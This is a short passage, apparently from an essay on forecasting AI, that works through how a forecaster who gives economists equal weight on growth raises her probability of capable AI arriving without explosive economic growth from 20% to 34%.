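A forecaster who changes only her growth forecast also becomes more likely to expect capable AI without explosive growth. In the worked example, she initially gave a 20% chance that AI would be able to do most cognitive work within five years without explosive growth soon after. Giving the economists equal weight on growth raises that chance to 34%, about twice her new probability of both the capability and explosive growth.
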